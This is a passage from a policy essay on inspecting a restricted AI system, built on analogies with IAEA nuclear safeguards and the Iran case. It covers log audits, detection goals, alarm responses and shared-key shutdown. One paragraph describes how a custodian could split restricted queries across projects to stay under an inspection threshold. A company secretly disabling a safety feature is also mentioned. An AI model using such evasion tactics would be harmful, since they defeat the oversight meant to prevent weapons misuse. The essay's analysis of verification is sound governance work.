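An inspector who reads an AI's answer about a toxin knows exactly what the custodian learned, but not whether anything is wrong. The same answer could help a team design an antidote or a weapon, and the log would be identical in both cases. A nuclear inspector who weighs a drum and finds it empty has the opposite problem, knowing that something is wrong but not where the plutonium went.

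Cankaya regards the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect, harder than secret training or the use of an unapproved model. A computer can check whether a model was on an approved list, but inspectors have to judge whether its answers served a forbidden purpose, and two competent inspectors might disagree. A custodian could make that judgement harder by giving its questions an innocent explanation or by spreading them among legitimate projects.

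Scientist AI's format may give inspectors even less evidence of a user's purpose. Chatbot users often mention what they are trying to do, but the predictor can return a probability for a bare statement, which need not reveal why anyone wants to know. Requiring scientists to attach each question to a registered project would restore some of that context, though the custodian would supply it.

The inspectorate would have to compare the log with evidence from outside it. Krawec notes that the IAEA draws its conclusions by cross-checking what governments report, what inspectors find and what it learns from other sources. For a guarded AI, inspectors might ask whether a declared vaccine project had a laboratory, ordered suitable materials and eventually produced results. A team that asked thousands of questions about a virus but never tested a vaccine would warrant a visit. These checks take much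 longer than reading an answer, and many honest projects also fail and leave nothing behind.

### Inspecting without learning the secrets

Even an honest custodian may want to keep its log private, because its questions would show which drugs a company was developing, which ideas had failed, or which weaknesses a government had found in its own defences. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and see it as the main political obstacle to some agreements on AI. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium without learning much about how the plant works, but inspectors of a guarded AI would need to examine the sensitive information itself.

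Hashes protect the records that inspectors don't select, but a person or machine still has to read the ones they do. Cankaya proposes that computers read them in a sealed room inside the custodian's own data centre. At least three separate machines would examine each selected record, one trusted by the custodian, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. A verdict could leave the room only if the machines' results matched, and if they showed nothing wrong, the inspectors would learn only that. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the governments would build and guard together.

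Arms-control researchers have tried something similar with nuclear warheads. They built instruments that measure a warhead's radiation but show inspectors only whether it passed, so that its design stays secret. According to Cankaya, three decades of attempts to make electronics that rival governments could both trust have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his design, each side checks the other's machines, so they don't need a shared chip.

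Such a system would work well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a record matches its hash, but much less well for judging purpose. If the machines flagged 1,000 answers out of a million, the custodian would probably have to let people read them, and they would tend to be its most sensitive answers. A custodian might reasonably refuse to show them to inspectors from a rival country, but a dishonest custodian could give the same reason for refusing.

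### Letting outside evaluators in

Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot used existing chips' security features, which can let two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data. But safety evaluations examine what a model can do and don't show what its custodian has asked it.

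A custodian could let evaluators work inside the organisation, with access similar to an employee's. This would not require electronics that both sides trust, so it may be a more practical starting point than a sealed room of computers. Evaluators who talk to staff every day may also notice things that aren't in any log.

However, evaluators with an employee's access can't see everything that others have asked the model. A small group that wanted to misuse it could hide its work from the evaluators the same way it hid it from colleagues.

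The custodian would probably also want to check the evaluators' reports before publication. It would have a legitimate reason to remove a dangerous question and its answer from a public report. But if the custodian were misusing that question and answer, the same redaction would remove the evidence.

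## Who would set the numbers for AI, and what would follow an alarm?

Even if an inspectorate could see everything a custodian asks the AI, someone would have to decide how much misuse it is allowed to miss, and someone would have to act on its alarms. Governments have faced both problems with nuclear weapons and have found the second much harder.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so foreign inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and that the United States wanted seven. Visits would reassure the other side but also give it a chance to spy. The two governments also disagreed about other things, and the treaty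 they signed later that year left out underground tests.

Neither number came from a seismologist, who could have estimated the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors a year and five were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and recognised every test site they visited, three visits would give them a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would give them 55%. Instruments can't determine whether 55% is enough, because that depends on how dangerous a few secret tests would be and how much spying the host would tolerate.

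Daley takes the general argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Evidence limits the range of sensible answers, because instruments have detection limits, cheating has drawbacks, and false alarm rates can be measured. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

They can also exploit the uncertainty. A country can muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how useful this is depends on the geology, the construction work and what other traces the test leaves. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured cheating, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be and what would happen to a government caught trying it, but neither side's standard followed from the science.

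The same argument would arise over a guarded AI. The table uses the earlier example, in which a log holds one million answers, 20 of them are diverted, and inspectors recognise every diverted answer they read.

| Chance of finding at least one diverted answer | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3 |
| 50% | 9 or 10 |
| 90% | 30 |
| 99% | 57 |

Statisticians can calculate what each row would require, but they can't decide which row to adopt. A custodian that wants weak inspection will complain about the cost, and a government that wants no agreement can insist on a 99% chance of detection, then object to the 1% chance of missing misuse.

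In a sensible division of work, the IAEA's expert panel, SAGSI, proposed the detection goals, and the agency then presented them to its Board of Governors, which is made up of government representatives. For AI, a technical panel could similarly estimate how much each level of inspection would cost and how much misuse it would miss, and governments could choose among the levels. AI companies currently do both jobs when they set the thresholds for their own models.

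Daley wants the technical work to begin before governments commit to positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, developing and trying out methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, so Daley proposes short cycles for AI, with results that the parties can revise.

He also warns that better monitoring may make agreement harder. If inspectors can infer more from each record, the custodian will want to hand over fewer. Less access leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents at home use it to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes the custodian worry more about spying.

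### Should the goals be public?

Published goals give inspectors a basis for their budget. If governments have agreed to a 90% chance of detection, which requires 30 readers, but pay for only three, anyone can point out the shortfall. Honest custodians can see in advance what they have to record. Publication may also help deterrence, since the IAEA wrote in 1983 that safeguards must both be effective and "be perceived to be effective".

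A custodian could also read the goals and learn how much misuse would go unnoticed. This is less dangerous with plutonium, because a government that knows inspectors are looking for 8 kilograms still needs several kilograms for a bomb. An AI inspectorate might announce that it investigates any project receiving more than 50 restricted answers a month. A weapons team could then split its work among four projects, ask for 49 answers in each, and receive 196 a month without triggering an investigation. Nobody could be sure that a weapon needed more than that. Honest staff might also start treating 49 answers a month as an allowance.

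The inspectorate could publish its goals but keep secret how it selects what to examine. Knowing that inspectors have a 90% chance of finding something doesn't help a custodian much if the inspectors choose their sample at random. Daley suggests something similar for tests of the monitoring system. A jointly trusted panel would try to defeat the system, keep the successful methods secret, and release its conclusions with their range of uncertainty. He also suggests that the parties agree beforehand on the kind of cheating to test for and disclose who pays for the tests.

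Deciding what to do with a bad result is harder. If the goal is 90% and the panel measures 40%, publishing the figure might encourage a cheat. Keeping it secret would leave other governments relying on protection they don't have, as outsiders did with the accounting system at Britain's THORP plant. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the participating governments at once and the public after a fixed period for repairs.

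### From an inspector to the Security Council

The IAEA's director general must promptly tell the Board if staff conclude that a government has diverted nuclear material, or if they cannot verify that it hasn't. A government therefore can't avoid an alarm by refusing inspectors, blocking their equipment or failing to report material. An AI inspectorate would need this rule even more, because it will seldom be able to prove what an answer was for, but could much more easily establish that a log has a gap or that a visit was refused.

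When the Board finds that a government has broken its agreement, it must call on the government to correct the breach and report it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the government does nothing within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The IAEA can also suspend the country's membership rights. The Security Council decides whether to impose binding sanctions, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them.

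The 1983 booklet admits that detection might not worry a government that expected no effective punishment. It also says that states are "very reluctant to specify in advance" what sanctions they would impose for a breach. It describes the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy in 1936 and the UN's against Southern Rhodesia in 1968 as not very effective. It says the separate reactions of individual governments would probably matter more, and would vary with the offender's political position and its dependence on foreign supplies. A government with powerful allies could therefore expect a milder response.

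### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors had a good account of Iran's most dangerous uranium until the bombing began. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms that Iran had enriched to up to 60%. The other 8 kilograms contained at most 4.8 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

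The alarm came on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Reuters reported that inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors.

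The attack came one day after the Board's finding, although no inspector had reported the diversion of a significant quantity. The finding can hardly have prompted the attack, since a campaign on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare. Israel had not waited for an alarm in 1981 either, when it bombed Iraq's reactor while the IAEA considered Iraq to be abiding by its safeguards obligations.

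Because of the bombing, the agency can also no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. In February 2026 it told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

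On 19 November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. By then, 524 days had passed since the first attack. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of unirradiated highly enriched uranium within one month.

Pressure on Iran has not restored access. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The Board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding information about the uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Ending the agreement may have changed little in practice, because Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

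The report to the Security Council was slower still. In June 2026, the Board of the IAEA said only that it was ready to decide the report's timing and content. It voted to report Iran on 9 September, nearly fifteen months after its original finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China had opposed the decision.

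Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the UN panel monitoring sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The Council did impose several rounds of sanctions after the Board reported Iran to it in 2006, so this route can work if no permanent member objects.

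Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran's explanation serves its own interests, but other governments may share its worry about attack. Telling inspectors the location of something valuable can help an attacker find it, and the custodian of a guarded AI could raise the same objection about its data centre.

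### An IAEA for AI

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave qualified support to such an agency. It would need access to the largest data centres and the chip supply, and nearly all governments would have to trust it as a neutral fact-finder. Brundage thinks chips should be easier to track than nuclear material because the industry depends on very few companies, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML.

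He expects governments to agree on some minimum rules, since hardly anyone wants AI to make biological weapons easy to build. Audits against those rules would assure each competitor that the others were taking basic precautions, so none would feel forced to abandon its own.

Iran convinced Brundage that this would not be enough. The IAEA had access, and few people doubted its main conclusions, but the bombing happened anyway. He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could observe large-scale enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. His AI example is a company that secretly disables an important safety feature because it slows down research. An inspectorate for a guarded AI would spend most of its time on that last mile, because it would already know that the custodian had the system.

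There may also be less time to respond to an alarm about AI than to a nuclear one. The 2015 nuclear deal was designed so that Iran would need about a year to build a weapon if it decided to. Brundage thinks some important changes to an AI system could take only hours or even seconds, though he says nobody knows whether the most dangerous changes could happen that fast.

One objection to the comparison is that AI is a general-purpose technology used by hospitals, banks and schools, and no agency could inspect them all as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. This is a strong argument against one inspectorate for all AI, but a weaker one against inspecting a single restricted system with a known custodian.

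The IAEA's history suggests two more serious objections. The agency was founded in 1957 and carried out its first inspection in 1962, but West Germany and Italy did not join the non-proliferation treaty until 1975, and Japan not until 1976. An AI agency that took 19 years to bring in the main industrial countries would be setting rules for obsolete systems. The treaty also exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from the full inspections it requires of all other members. On the same terms, an AI agency would exempt the governments most likely to control the strongest systems.

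### A coalition as custodian

In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio proposed making the custodian a coalition of governments, which would develop and control the most advanced AI. Companies could do much of the work, but the governments would make the decisions. He doesn't want a single government in charge, because the power could corrupt it. If ten governments decided together, he argues, their decisions could survive one "bad apple".

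The members would sign a treaty with verification, so they could prefer it to no treaty even if they didn't trust one another. Bengio would ideally start with democracies and eventually admit the rest of the world. He sees an opportunity for middle powers such as Canada, which could gain a say by developing safer AI than the leading countries have.

Wiblin objected that the coalition could abuse its power. Ten or twenty governments might act together to oppress everyone else, or one member might later seize control. The leaders might also use the AI against their own citizens. Wiblin added that a company at least doesn't have an army yet. Bengio answered that the treaty must state the coalition's mission and commitments clearly, but conceded that success was not guaranteed.

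His answer works better against a single dishonest member than against a dishonest majority. Members have good reason to watch one another, but if they all want the same weapon, none of them has a reason to raise the alarm. Inspectors from countries outside the coalition would be more likely to object. The coalition would have to give them access before it had anything to hide, because it would be unlikely to do so afterwards.

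### What governments could agree beforehand

If the custodian is the United States or China, it can veto any Security Council action against it, and other governments would hardly risk war over a suspicious log. The most promising responses therefore take effect without a vote.

One way to stop a model after an alarm is to encrypt it in advance and split the key among several holders, so that the model runs only when enough of them contribute their parts. If ten governments held parts and any seven could run the model, four could stop it by withholding theirs. The other six could not override them, whereas in the Security Council a single permanent member's veto can protect the accused.

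Requiring seven governments to agree is a compromise. Seven could still misuse the system together. Requiring nine would make that harder, but any two could then halt medical research over an unrelated quarrel.

The inspectorate could also approve continued use for one month at a time. If the custodian shut inspectors out, its approval would lapse and it would lose use of the AI, instead of gaining a year and a half without supervision. But an alarm alone should not stop the system. If it did, a 5% false alarm probability at each monthly check would give an honest custodian a 46% chance of at least one unjustified shutdown a year. Even at 1%, the chance would be 11%.

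The response should therefore depend on what inspectors have established:

| What has happened | Response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|
| An alarm the custodian has not yet explained | Wider inspection, with more of the log read and the team interviewed |
| A refused visit or a gap in the log | Suspended access until inspectors can check again |
| Confirmed misuse | Keyholders withdraw their parts, and other governments impose trade penalties already written into the agreement |

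Daley proposes a similar scale of penalties for an agreement between the United States and China, including closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access. Governments might accept such terms more readily than traditional sanctions, because they would be agreeing to conditions for using a shared system before anyone was accused.

Shared keys and monthly approvals work only if the custodian has no complete copy of the model. A major government that trained the model itself could keep a copy, and would have little reason to let foreigners switch the model off. It might accept the arrangement if a rival put its own system under the same rules. Each government could then threaten to abandon the rules if the other ended inspections, but doing so would leave both systems without inspectors.
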